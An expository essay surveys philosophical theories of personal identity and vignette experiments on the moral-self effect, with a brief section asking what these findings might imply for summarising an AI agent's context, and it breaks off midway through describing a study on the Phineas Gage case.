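# Moral character and episodic memory in judgments of personal identity, and what they imply for AI context compaction

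## Memory, character and the question of who remains the same person

Philosophers have long studied personal identity, or what it takes for someone to remain the same person over time, and experimental psychologists now study it too. Memory and moral character are two of the answers people give. In most lives both last, more or less, so nobody has to choose between them, but a person can lose one and keep the other. For example, one man in his sixties might no longer recall his wedding, his working life or what he did this morning, yet be as gentle and honest with his family as he ever was. Another might remember every year of his life in detail but have turned cruel, mocking his wife, stealing from his children and not caring whom he hurts. Which of them is still the man his family knew?

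Participants in experiments tend to judge that a change in moral character alters someone's identity more than other mental changes, including memory loss. Psychologists call this the moral-self effect. It is somewhat at odds with a long philosophical tradition, usually traced to John Locke, that bases personal identity mainly on memory.

### One and the same, or merely alike

"Same" has two meanings, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them. Numerical identity is being one and the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) has a homely example, a dog called Oscar in two photographs. In one he is a puppy, and in the other he is old and has a grey muzzle. There is one dog in the two pictures, however little the pictures have in common. (How can one dog both have and lack a grey muzzle? The most popular answers are that he lacks it at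 one time and has it at another, or that the two pictures show different stages of one long dog-life.)

Two things are similar, or qualitatively identical, to the extent that they share properties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* points out, two poodles are more similar than a poodle and a Great Dane, which share little beyond what goes with being a dog. Numerical identity has no degrees and holds only between a thing and itself. The old dog either is Oscar or isn't, and no other dog is Oscar, however similar.

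Everyday talk mixes being the same individual with having the same character. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered the remark that, after his accident, a man is "no longer the same person". The speaker means only that the man's character has changed, though the remark sounds contradictory because "he" refers to one man before and after the accident. Parfit added that he might well believe he would not be the same person after his marriage, but that this would not make marriage death.

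According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, the question whether someone is still the same person after a great loss of memory or a dramatic change in character takes numerical identity for granted. Only someone who still exists can have become a different person in this sense. If that is right, each of the two men above is still numerically the man his wife married, whatever else his family has lost. But Parfit mentioned a view on which some qualitative changes are so deep that the original person ceases to exist and someone else takes his place. So we can't rule out, from the wording alone, that a family who says a relative is a different person means it literally.

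### Locke's memory view and Reid's officer

Locke added his chapter on identity to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He held that consciousness makes such a being the same person over time, so a person's identity reaches back "as far as this consciousness can be extended backwards" to past actions and thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes the imaginary cases he used to support this view. If the soul of a prince entered the body of a cobbler and brought its princely thoughts along, the prince would now be living in the cobbler's body. If Socrates awake and Socrates asleep did not share the same consciousness, it would be unjust to punish the waking Socrates for the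 sleeping Socrates's thoughts.

That last case shows why Locke treated "person" as a forensic term, a word for beings who can answer for what they did.

Read as a claim about memory, the view is that a person today is the person who did some past thing if and only if he can now remember doing it. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published the standard objection in 1785. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. Late in life he becomes a general, and he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy. Numerical identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general is the boy. But the general cannot remember the flogging, so the same test also implies that he is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

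A natural way to remove the contradiction is to count indirect links as well as direct ones, so that the general is the boy because he remembers a time at which he remembered being the boy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another problem that this change doesn't solve. Nobody remembers anything from dreamless sleep, and nobody remembers anything during it. No chain of memories therefore connects you to the person who slept dreamlessly in your bed last night, and the view absurdly implies that this person was someone else.

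In 1736, Bishop Joseph Butler objected that explaining personal identity by memory is circular. You can only remember your own experiences, so you must already know whose experience it was before you can call an apparent memory genuine. Later philosophers answered with "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's.

Locke may not have held the view that Reid attacked. Margaret Atherton, whose reading is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Locke wrote at length about forgetfulness, and that a person is conscious even when he is remembering nothing. On her reading, a person is a single centre of consciousness, and memory at most gives that centre access to its past. Still, people who call a theory Lockean usually mean the memory view. On that view, the cruel man clearly has the stronger claim to be the same person,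 because he remembers everything. The forgetful man fails the original test, and passes the repaired one only if he still recalls something from a time when he recalled more. Participants in the experiments tend to rank the two men the other way, judging the forgetful man more likely to be the same person.

### Parfit's connectedness and continuity

Parfit kept what seemed right in Locke and dropped the idea that memory has to carry everything. In an article of 1971, Parfit, in *Personal Identity*, started from what he called direct psychological relations. One holds between an experience and the later memory of it. Another holds between an intention and the later action that carries it out. A third holds between different expressions of some lasting characteristic, as when the same stubbornness shows at twenty and at forty. (He framed these with "quasi" versions of memory and intention,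 to stay clear of Butler's circle.)

Psychological connectedness consists of such direct relations between a person at one time and a person at another. These relations can be few or many, weak or strong, so connectedness comes in degrees. It is not transitive. In Reid's example, the general is strongly connected with the officer, and the officer with the boy, but the general may have few direct links with the boy. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. It is transitive, so the general is continuous with the boy. Links other than memory can also connect people directly, without a chain. The general has forgotten the flogging, but if he has kept the boldness that sent the boy into the orchard, that trait still links them. Sleep is no longer a problem either, because beliefs and traits last through the night.

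Parfit used a case imagined by the philosopher David Wiggins to ask which of these relations is worth caring about. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, most of us would say that he survived. When both transplants succeed, he cannot be numerically identical with both people, since they are two and he was one. But his relation to each of them is the same one that counted as survival when only one half was transplanted. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. He concluded that the psychological relation, not numerical identity, is what matters in survival, meaning what a person has reason to want when he wants to go on living. The two coincide in ordinary life, so we rarely notice the difference.

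Numerical identity is all-or-nothing, but Parfit held that the relations that matter are mostly matters of degree. He imagined beings like us who reproduce by splitting, generation after generation. The first of them is as close to his immediate offshoots as any of us is to himself tomorrow. He may have no direct links to the thirtieth generation, though an unbroken chain joins them; Parfit compared that distance to the one between himself and his great-great-grandson. He suggested that connectedness is the more important element in survival, but admitted that he lacked the space to argue this fully for actual human lives. In *Reasons and Persons* he was more cautious and said that what matters is "connectedness and/or continuity", provided it has the right kind of cause. He also argued there that when connectedness is much reduced, the question "Will it be me?" may have no answer. Similarly,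 if some people revive a defunct club's name and rules, there may be no answer to whether they have reconvened the old club or started a new one, and someone who knows who met whom, and under what rules, is not missing any fact.

This theory does not specify how much a trait counts relative to a memory, and Parfit's remarks point in different directions. In the 1971 article he imagined two people fusing into one who keeps both sets of memories but must compromise on tastes, desires and politics. He wrote that "only the very self-satisfied" would regard such changes as death. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) asked whether a convict still deserves punishment for a crime from long ago. Forgetting the crime did not seem to him enough to make the punishment undeserved. He wrote that "changes of character would appear to be more relevant", although he called the subject extremely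 difficult and thought that the cause of the change would matter.

The same paper describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit great estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that agreeing would betray the man she married. The husband has lost his moral commitments but none of his memories, and Parfit found it understandable that she should treat him as a "later self" of the man she made the promise to. Parfit thus described an intuition close to the moral-self effect decades before anyone measured it with rating scales.

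### Kinds of memory, moral character and three diseases

"Losing one's memory" can mean several things. Episodic memory is memory of events one lived through, such as the rain on the day you arrived in Paris. Semantic memory is memory of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Procedural memory is memory of skills, such as riding a bicycle. Locke's view is about episodic memory. According to Parfit, most people with amnesia lose their memories of particular past experiences and some facts about their own lives, but remember other facts and still know how to speak or swim. A person can therefore lose much of the memory that Locke cared about and still be recognisably competent.

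Moral character is the set of lasting dispositions that others praise or blame a person for, such as honesty, empathy, loyalty or cruelty. Because these dispositions are lasting, a single lie does not make someone a dishonest person. Shyness and a quick wit also last, but they belong to personality more broadly, so a study that reports "personality change" may or may not be reporting moral change.

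Most of the real cases come from three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia (FTD) is a group of dementias whose behavioural form changes conduct and empathy early, often while memory holds up fairly well. It comes closer than any other disease to changing character alone, though patients typically become cold and tactless more than outright cruel. Alzheimer's disease (AD), the most common dementia, usually appears first as memory loss, and in its early stages it comes closer to affecting memory alone. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, because the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Researchers use it for comparison because families face a grave illness, but many patients keep their memory and character largely intact (some also develop FTD). The judgments of identity in this work come mostly from relatives who care for the patients, not from clinicians.

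### What to keep when something must go

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs step by step to work through a long task, such as repairing software. At each step the model can read a limited amount of text, called its context, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results from its tools. Context compaction replaces much of this text with a shorter summary so the agent can continue. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to any context. Do human judgments of identity offer any guidance about what to leave out of the summary?

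What people judge, what identity consists in, and what someone ought to preserve are separate questions. Psychologists can find out what people judge by asking enough of them, but the answers can't settle what identity consists in. People may use kindness as a sign that someone is still the same person, much as a court uses fingerprints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that having your fingerprints is not what makes a future person you; you could lose your fingers and survive. Some scholars read Locke as describing only how we judge that we are the same, not what sameness is. Most philosophers who have written on the matter since the early twentieth century favour some form of psychological continuity. A minority hold that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does, whatever happens to their mind.

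What ought to be preserved is a separate question from what makes someone the same person. If Parfit was right, even a settled account of numerical identity would leave that question open, though philosophers still dispute his view. The difference is visible without his argument. Suppose an illness made a man kind after a lifetime of cruelty. His family might well say he was a different person, but they would hardly ask the doctors to bring the cruelty back. And an engineer can have excellent reasons to keep a list of the files an agent has already changed, though nobody would consider that list part of anyone's identity.

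## Vignette experiments: judging a person who loses memories or morals

Researchers may not erase a volunteer's memories or conscience, so psychologists study how people judge such changes with vignettes, short invented stories in which one thing about a character changes and everything else stays the same. Participants read a story and rate how far the character is still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) reported five such studies in *The essential moral self*, and their main finding was the moral-self effect. Earlier vignette studies had tested only memory, and the answers seemed to support Locke's view.

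### Memory tested alone

Blok, Newman and Rips (2005) wrote the story that Strohminger and Nichols later adapted. In the near future, a man called Jim has a car accident and needs a brain transplant. In one version, the person who wakes up has a mind just like Jim's, and in another, he has lost his memories. Participants were more willing to say that he was no longer Jim when the memories were gone than when only the brain tissue had changed. Rips and colleagues (2007) used a similar story, in which the brain of a man called Jack is put into a robot. According to *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, participants tended to judge that the robot was still Jack only if the brain had kept his memories.

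In *Intuitions about personal identity*, Nichols and Bruno (2010) left out the surgery and asked people directly what someone in the future would need in order to be them. Tierney and colleagues report that over 70 per cent mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality, and that over 80 per cent disagreed when Nichols and Bruno then suggested that this future person "doesn't need to have any of your memories".

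This supports Locke less than it seems to. Participants who disagree are only saying that the future person needs some of their memories, perhaps only a few. Neither research team compared memory with other mental traits, so participants who insisted on memory might have insisted even more on kindness if asked.

People's answers also depended on how the question was asked. Nichols and Bruno adapted the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1970 thought experiment. They told participants to imagine a surgery that would permanently remove their distinctive mental states, including their thoughts, memories and personality traits. Afterwards, the doctors would have to give them a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain". So people tend to say that a future person with none of their memories wouldn't be them, yet they expect to feel the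 injections even after losing their memories and other distinctive mental states.

### Five versions of Jim

In the first of the 2014 studies, Jim is an accountant in Chicago in 2049. A car accident leaves him with a severe head injury, and doctors save him by replacing the damaged parts of his brain with tissue from a frozen stock. They then run psychological tests on "the transplant recipient", a phrase that avoids deciding in advance whether he is Jim. The five versions of the story differ only in what the tests find. In the control version, the recipient thinks and acts as Jim did before the accident. In the others he has lost one thing:

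- the ability to recognise objects, though he sees perfectly well (agnosia);
- all his desires (apathy);
- his memory of everything that happened before the accident (amnesia);
- his moral conscience, so that he can no longer judge right from wrong and the suffering of others no longer moves him.

Each of these four versions adds that, aside from this, he thinks and acts the same way as before.

Strohminger and Nichols gave 148 Americans one version each, about thirty people per version, and asked how far they agreed that the recipient was still Jim, on a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 for the control version, 2.7 for agnosia, 3.7 for amnesia, 3.7 for apathy and 4.8 for the loss of conscience. The small gap between agnosia and the control could easily be due to chance. Amnesia and apathy scored clearly above the control,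 and the loss of conscience scored clearly above both of them (p = .009, meaning that a gap this large would occur less than once in a hundred times if the versions made no real difference).

The average rating for amnesia was just on the "still Jim" side of neutral, so readers did not, on the whole, decide that a man who had forgotten his entire life was somebody else. The average for loss of conscience was on the other side of neutral by less than a point, far from complete disagreement. An average near the middle may come from many hesitant readers or from two confident camps. Compared with the control version, amnesia moved the rating by 1.4 points and loss of conscience by 2.5. Memory loss therefore had more than half the effect of moral loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory doesn't matter.

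The agnosia case is included to rule out the simple explanation that people judge identity only by how disabled someone is. A man who cannot identify the things in front of him would struggle to make breakfast, let alone do accounts, yet readers judged him to be Jim about as firmly as they did the healthy recipient.

Strohminger and Nichols also asked participants to explain their answers, and three coders who did not know the study's purpose sorted the explanations. In the conscience version, 61 per cent of participants volunteered that morality itself gives a person his identity. In the other versions, 34 per cent said this about memory (amnesia), 23 per cent about desires (apathy) and 13 per cent about object recognition. The rest gave other reasons, such as a further effect of the loss. One participant asked how the recipient could still be Jim if he remembered nothing he had been taught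 while growing up, and concluded that he "would have a different character/personality". This participant assumed the amnesia had erased what Jim learned growing up as well as his recollections. If others did too, some of the 1.4 points came from an imagined change of character, and losing memories alone would have a smaller effect.

### Pills that remove one trait

The second study asked about many particular traits instead of a few whole faculties. Strohminger and Nichols told 209 Americans to imagine pills that permanently alter only one part of a person's mind. Participants saw 62 traits on one page and rated how much a person would change by losing each, from 0 per cent ("They're the same person as before") to 100 per cent ("They're completely different now"). Some pills would do harm, such as the one that removes colour vision, while others would be cures, such as the one that removes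 psychopathy.

Five coders then sorted the traits into categories, and at least four had to agree. Moral traits averaged 60.7, personality traits 51.8, desires and preferences 40.4, memories 39.2 and perception 37.7. Moral traits scored significantly higher than every other category, while memories did not differ reliably from desires or perception. Going by these averages, losing a memory changes a person about as much as losing colour vision, which scored 40.6.

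But the memory average mixes very different things. Three of its six items are memories of events that someone lived through, and the other three are knowledge or skills. The three lived memories average 46.9 and the other three 31.5. The first group is itself a mixture, as a selection of the items in order shows:

| What the pill removes | Kind of trait | Average change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | moral (highest) | 73.6 |
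| Ability to recognise loved ones | recognition | 69.0 |
| Traumatic memories | lived memory | 65.5 |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | moral | 64.3 |
| Virtuousness | moral | 57.1 |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | lived memory | 53.4 |
| Religious piety | moral (lowest) | 52.1 |
| Knowledge of maths | knowledge | 44.5 |
| Nearsightedness | perception | 32.0 |
| Knowing how to play the piano | skill | 29.5 |
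| Memories of commuting to work | lived memory | 21.7 |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | skill | 20.4 |
| Ability to recognise celebrities | recognition | 18.9 |

Traumatic memories scored higher than ten of the twelve moral traits, with only psychopathy and paedophilia above them. Traumatic memories and memories of parents together average just over 59, close to morality's 60.7. Memories of commuting scored below nearsightedness, although they are also memories of lived experience and Locke's theory gives no obvious reason to treat them differently. Strohminger and Nichols remark that people apparently think a pair of glasses threatens someone's identity more than losing a whole stretch of experience does.

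Moral traits rank higher than memories as a group, but the two overlap, so "morals, not memory" is a poor summary of these results. Participants thought that losing certain memories would change a person about as much as losing a typical moral trait, and that losing certain other memories would hardly matter. The kind of memory (episodic, semantic or procedural) explains only part of this variation, because the episodic items range from near the top of the list to near the bottom.

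Strohminger and Nichols think a memory matters to the extent that it connects someone with other people. The two recognition items are their clearest evidence, because both describe the same deficit and differ only in whose faces are affected. On these ratings, a person who can't recognise film stars has changed very little, while one who can't recognise his own children has changed almost as much as someone cured of psychopathy.

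I would not lean too hard on "social", however, and the data don't require it.

The items also differ in how much feeling they carry, from strong feeling for memories of parents and trauma to almost none for memories of a commute. A trauma, such as living through an earthquake, need not involve anyone else. A pill that erased the memory of a trauma might also take away years of fear, so participants may have been rating the calmer person who would result rather than the missing memory, much as the reader of Jim's story rated his lost upbringing.

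The item table is also limited because its moral items are mostly broad dispositions, such as empathy or criminality, while its lived memories each cover only part of a life. Nobody rated a pill that removes every lived memory at once. The closest case is Jim's amnesia. He loses all his memories in one version and his entire conscience in the other, and the moral loss scored higher.

The scores for personality traits also overlap with those for moral traits. Losing one's shyness scored 57.3, slightly above losing one's virtuousness. Because the list had only four personality traits, Strohminger and Nichols thought the comparison needed a better test, which they ran in the fourth study.

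### Souls, reincarnation and an old friend

In the third study, 318 Americans imagined that a man's soul had moved to a new body with none of his original traits. They rated whether each of 66 traits would transfer with the soul, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Moral traits averaged 4.73, memories 4.21, desires and preferences 4.14, perceptual traits 2.36 and bodily traits 2.19. Honesty scored 5.40, and fingerprints, the lowest-rated trait, scored 1.61. Participants who believed in souls ranked the categories in the same order as those who did not.

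Morality's lead over memory is only about half a point, and both averages are above the midpoint, so participants leaned towards thinking that memories travel with the soul. (According to the paper, the analysis excludes virginity, which coders had classed as both moral and bodily, but the published moral average matches the item table only if virginity is included. Without it, the average is 4.87 and the lead is slightly larger.) Some preferences also scored as high as vices. Participants thought a taste for rap music, at 4.67, was slightly more likely to travel with the soul than a habit of theft, at 4.58.

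The fourth study compared moral traits with personality traits and left out memory. Strohminger and Nichols told 118 Americans that someone had been reincarnated with their "true self" intact, though some superficial traits might have changed. Participants then saw ten pairs of one moral and one personality trait, and chose which trait was more likely to have survived. They picked the moral one about 73 per cent of the time. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings and wholesomeness, the lowest-scoring moral trait, in 58.5 per cent. Among the personality traits, creativity scored highest at 46.6 per cent, and messiness scored 5.9 per cent.

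Strohminger and Nichols argue that participants did not simply choose the traits they admired. They say that people consider intelligence and creativity more desirable than compassion and wholesomeness, but participants chose compassion and wholesomeness more often.

In the fifth study, 79 American participants imagined meeting a friend they had last seen 40 years earlier, when he was 25. This scenario involved no surgery, pills or souls. Participants rated how far each of 56 changes would alter the friend's true self, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral changes averaged 62.3, personality changes 45.3, changes in basic cognition (such as attention span) 38.1, memory 36.1, preferences 31.1 and perception 29.7. Becoming racist scored 74.1 and becoming cruel 70.6. Moral improvements also scored highly, with 61.0 for becoming honest and 61.9 for becoming forgiving.

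Every moral change in this study scored higher than every memory change. That result looks clearer than the pill study's, but the choice of items may have contributed to it. The highest-scoring memory change, at 48.5, was that his childhood memories had faded, not that he had lost them. The list had nothing like the pill study's loss of traumatic memories or of afternoons with parents. It did include calculus, French and riding a bike, which lowered the average for memory changes.

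Strohminger and Nichols also tested whether moral change stands out merely because it is unusual, since old people commonly grow forgetful but fewer turn cruel. They asked the same participants to estimate how many people undergo each change. The rarer participants thought a change was, the less they thought it altered the friend's true self, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. In *Philosophy (Psychology): Personal Identity*, a video about the research, Strohminger and Nichols make a similar point about traits. Plenty of people are nice, but losing one's niceness seems to change identity far more than losing a rare taste for watermelon soaked in beef juice.

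### Can a man lose only his conscience?

Readers of Jim's story have to accept that he has lost all moral conscience but otherwise thinks and acts as before, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Suppose Jim, an accountant, finds a mistake in a client's books that would let him pocket ten thousand dollars unnoticed. Before the accident he would have reported it because keeping the money would be wrong. Now he can't make that judgment, so he must either keep the money, which changes how he acts, or report the mistake for some other reason, perhaps fear of prison or habit, which changes how he thinks.

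The story can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, Jim behaves just as he did before and lacks only the conscience that used to lie behind his behavior. An average of 4.8 would then be remarkable, because it would mean that people care about an inner conscience even when its absence makes no visible difference. On a looser reading, "aside from this" also covers the effects of the loss, and readers have to work out for themselves what those are. One might picture a tactless accountant who cheats a bit on expenses, and another a murderer, so the participants may have rated moral changes of very different sizes.

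The apathy version suggests that these imagined consequences don't explain the whole effect. A man who wants nothing would not get out of bed, go to the office or phone his sister, so taking away his desires should disrupt more of his conduct than taking away his conscience. If readers were rating the breadth of the disruption, he should have scored at least as high as the man without a conscience, but he scored 1.1 points lower. Agnosia would also disrupt most of an ordinary day, but it barely changed the rating. Readers may still have given more weight to consequences that hurt other people, or they may not have thought through what apathy would do.

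A middle position is that a man can lose his conscience but keep much of his conduct. He may still know which actions other people call wrong, as a colour-blind driver knows that the top light means stop. He could be polite, pay his taxes and remember birthdays because he has learned that life goes better that way. His behaviour would change mainly where he could hurt someone without consequences for himself. This seems coherent, but it is much more specific than the sentence that participants read.

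This problem affects the fifth study less. "Cruel" and "honest" already describe how a man behaves, so participants did not have to imagine a moral change without a change in behaviour. The moral-self effect appeared there too, so it doesn't depend on whether the conscienceless Jim is possible.

### Invented changes and real ones

These experiments are a good measure of how people rank changes that a researcher has stipulated. The ranking held up both when each participant rated 62 traits side by side and when each read only one version of Jim's story. The second result matters because seeing the traits together encourages people to compare them, whereas Jim's readers had nothing to compare him with. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication, with extensions that compare morality with ideology and religion. *Investigating the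 Moral Self* describes a later study by Prinz and Nichols (2016), in which moral change, whether for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

The scores are less informative than their ranking. Losing one's empathy and losing one's memories of one's parents can't be measured in a common unit, so a higher score may reflect a more important kind of trait or just a bigger change. A rating of 60 per cent also doesn't mean that 60 per cent of a person has gone. The wording varied between studies ("still Jim", "the same person as before", "true self"), and critics object that such ratings may measure similarity rather than numerical identity.

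We also can't infer from a rating how people will treat someone for every purpose. Tierney and colleagues had participants read either that a person's core identity changes greatly around the end of college or that it stays stable. Some then imagined having cheated on an exam. Those who had read about great change thought they deserved less punishment if they had cheated a year ago, but not if they had cheated last week. Others imagined an upcoming root canal, and what they had read made no significant difference to how anxious they felt. As with the painful injections, people seem to disregard changes in their traits when they think about future pain. Results like these have led many philosophers to distrust thought experiments about identity, according to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, although people may also answer inconsistently because they are sensitive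 to real differences between the cases.

All five studies in the 2014 paper asked Americans, recruited online, about somebody else. Strohminger and Nichols suspect that asking about somebody else matters. A person who lost all his episodic memories might feel adrift in a way his friends would hardly notice, since what they love about him could still be there. Memory may therefore count for more when people judge their own identity, which these experiments did not test.

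They also did not test how anyone reacts to a real change. The paper opens with the famous case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 and whose friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". But Shoemaker and Tobia, in a review of research on personal identity, warn that it is unclear whether the familiar version of his story is accurate. Even if it is accurate, Gage's friends were in a very different position from the participants who read about Jim. A participant reads one sentence about a stranger, takes it as true and moves a slider. Someone whose husband is becoming colder has to work out over months whether he has really changed, whether he is ill or only tired, and which of the changes will last. She also remembers him as he was, and she still lives with him.

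## Experiments on why moral change counts for so much

Participants in the vignette experiments ranked moral change above memory loss, but we can't tell why from their ratings. Psychologists have proposed that moral change counts so much because it damages relationships, because moral traits shape many other traits, or because people believe that everyone is good deep down and so see someone who turns bad as departing from who he really is. More than one of these explanations could be true.

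### Damage to relationships

In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) proposed that when people judge identity, they consider how a change would affect someone's relationships. If a man stops believing that stealing is wrong, his friends will start locking things away when he visits and eventually stop inviting him. If he forgets last summer's holiday instead, they will show him the photographs. On this view, a belief matters to the extent that it ties someone to a community.

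To test whether moral change counts for so much because it affects relationships, researchers compared two kinds of moral belief. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. A man who changes his mind about murder will probably lose more friends than one who changes his mind about abortion. If relationships are what count, he should also seem more changed, even though both beliefs are moral.

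In the first study, 103 American adults imagined that a pill had changed one thing about them, and rated how much they would change on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, similar to the one in the 2014 pill study. They made the same ratings for a stranger called Chris, and also rated how important each thing was to them, from 1 to 7.

| What the pill changes | Change in oneself (%) | Change in Chris (%) | Importance to the participant |
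|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs | 41.5 | 43.4 | 5.2 |
| Controversial moral beliefs | 35.1 | 35.9 | 4.4 |
| Memories | 35.5 | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| Preferences | 27.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

Shared moral beliefs scored reliably higher than controversial ones, as predicted. They also scored higher than memories, but that difference was statistically reliable only in the second study, which had 266 participants (49.3 against 40.1). This moral-self effect is weaker than in the 2014 ratings, possibly because the materials differed. The 2014 items were mostly moral traits, such as cowardice, whereas these were beliefs, and someone can stop believing that theft is wrong without ever stealing. Participants also imagined remembering an event differently, rather than losing the memory.

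A simpler explanation, that people give high ratings to whatever they care about, seems to be only partly right. The table shows that participants cared about memories no more than about preferences, but thought that a change in memories would alter them more. Caring did make some difference in the second study, where participants gave an average rating of 49.8 when they read that the pill had acted on things Chris cared about deeply, and 39.7 when it had acted on things Chris did not care about.

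The second study also asked how much each change would affect the participant's own relationships. Among participants judging a Chris who cared about what had changed, greater expected damage to relationships correlated with higher ratings of identity change in all four categories, including memories (correlations of .57 or more, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When Chris didn't care, there was no reliable correlation.

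In the third study, 115 participants judged that a change in shared moral beliefs would alter identity about 17 points more than a change in controversial ones. A mediation analysis estimated how much of this gap other variables could account for. Participants expected a change in controversial beliefs to affect their relationships 1.09 points less on a seven-point scale, and each of those points was associated with 8.35 points of identity change. Multiplying the two gives 9.1 points, a little over half the gap. The same calculation for importance gives 7.1 points, about two fifths of the gap.

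Heiphetz and colleagues concluded that relationships explained the gap and importance did not, because the gap was no longer significant after controlling for relationships (p = .07) but was still significant after controlling for importance (p = .04). When they put both into one model, importance also fell short of significance (p = .08). All these p-values are close to .05, so they give only weak grounds for preferring one explanation to the other.

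The direction of causation is also unclear. Nobody manipulated the relationships, so participants may have expected to lose friends because they would have become a different person. And because the analysis compared one kind of moral belief with another, it doesn't show how much of the gap between morality and memory comes from relationships, although the correlations for memories suggest that the explanation might extend to them.

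In *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, Strohminger offers a related explanation that starts from why anyone keeps track of individuals. Few animals recognise one another individually, and those that do are social and need to know who has helped them and who has cheated. She suggests that when people ask who someone is "deep down", they are trying to work out what he will be like as a social partner. This would explain why empathy matters so much to identity even though it is useless for telling people apart, since nearly everyone has it. It would also explain why readers cared about the conscience of Jim, whom they would never meet.

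One of her own findings fits this explanation less well. People who score high in psychopathy give morality less weight when they judge the identity of others, even though they have as much to lose from a dishonest business partner as anyone else. She says this is the only time she has failed to find the effect. The finding fits better with another possibility she considers, that people judge others by whatever they themselves value.

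### Traits that shape other traits

Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016), in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity*, did not assume that any one kind of trait matters most. They argued that a trait matters to identity in proportion to how many of a person's other traits it is causally linked to, either as a cause or as an effect. They call this causal centrality. One of their stories is about a man called Jack, who is shy and awkward, likes solitary activities and has strong memories of playing alone as a child. They wrote several versions, which differ only in what causes what:

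```
Version A   childhood memories  -->  shyness
            childhood memories  -->  solitary activities
            childhood memories  -->  awkward manner

Version B   shyness             -->  childhood memories
            shyness             -->  solitary activities
            shyness             -->  awkward manner

Version C   shyness             -->  childhood memories
            solitary activities -->  childhood memories
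            awkward manner      -->  childhood memories
```

A trait's centrality is the number of arrows that touch it, whichever way they point. In version A, Jack's memories have three arrows and his shyness has one. Version B reverses these numbers. In version C, the memories have three arrows again, although they cause nothing.

The 56 participants in the analysis each read six such stories, each about a different person. After each story they saw two candidates, one missing the trait with three links and the other missing a trait with only one, and chose which was more likely to be the person in the story. They chose the candidate who had kept the three-link trait 70 per cent of the time when that trait was the cause of the others, and 61 per cent of the time when it was the effect. An older measure, causal depth, gives more weight to causes than to effects, so it wrongly predicts that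 people will choose the candidate who kept the cause in version C. Memories and shyness swapped places between versions, so the results can't be due to one of them mattering more.

This is good evidence that causal links affect judgments of identity, because the researchers changed the links themselves. It is harder to say how much the links explain outside such stories. In another experiment, 239 participants marked which of 16 features of a person, such as honesty, hobbies and childhood memories, caused which others. They also rated how much a change in each feature would disrupt identity. Participants rated changes to features with more causal links as more disruptive, with correlations of .60 for oneself, .62 for someone close and .44 for people in general.

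But the researchers included four of the 16 features (height, hunger, and knowledge of maths and of music) because they expected them to matter little. Without those four, the correlations fell to .17, .18 and −.17, and none was reliable. Correlations calculated separately for each participant stayed slightly positive on average. Counting links is therefore a good way to separate important features, such as honesty, from unimportant ones, such as height, but a poor way to rank the features people consider important.

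Personal goals, not moral traits, had the most links, whether people were thinking about themselves or about others. When they thought about someone else, important childhood memories came second, with about seven links, and no moral trait was among the top three. Strohminger writes that Chen and colleagues found morality to be the most causally central feature of the mind, but their published counts do not support this. If only the number of links mattered, childhood memories should outrank honesty in judgments about other people, but in most of these experiments moral traits outrank memories.

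Causal centrality does better at explaining the differences among memories, such as why memories of time with one's parents scored far above memories of commuting in the pill study. People presumably think that time with their parents shaped much of who they are and that commuting had little effect.

The high count for personal goals also fits the rival proposal that identity depends on purpose. On a conference poster, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose describe a story about Stanley, a skilled hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident. They varied whether he kept his purpose and whether he kept his moral character. From three studies, they concluded that purpose directly affected judgments of identity and morality did not. The poster gives too little detail about the method to overturn the moral-self effect. But a man who loses his conscience may well lose many of his aims too, and most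 of the experiments do not separate these two losses.

### Turning bad and turning good

Phineas Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod injured him. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested whether people would judge him the same way if the injury had made him kinder. Each of 140 participants read one of two stories. In one, a kind Phineas who enjoys helping people becomes a cruel man who enjoys harming them. In the other, a cruel Phineas becomes kind. The two changes are equally large. Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to show whether they sided with Art, who thinks that Phineas has changed but is still the same person (1), or Bart, who thinks that Phineas no longer exists and that someone else has taken his place (7).

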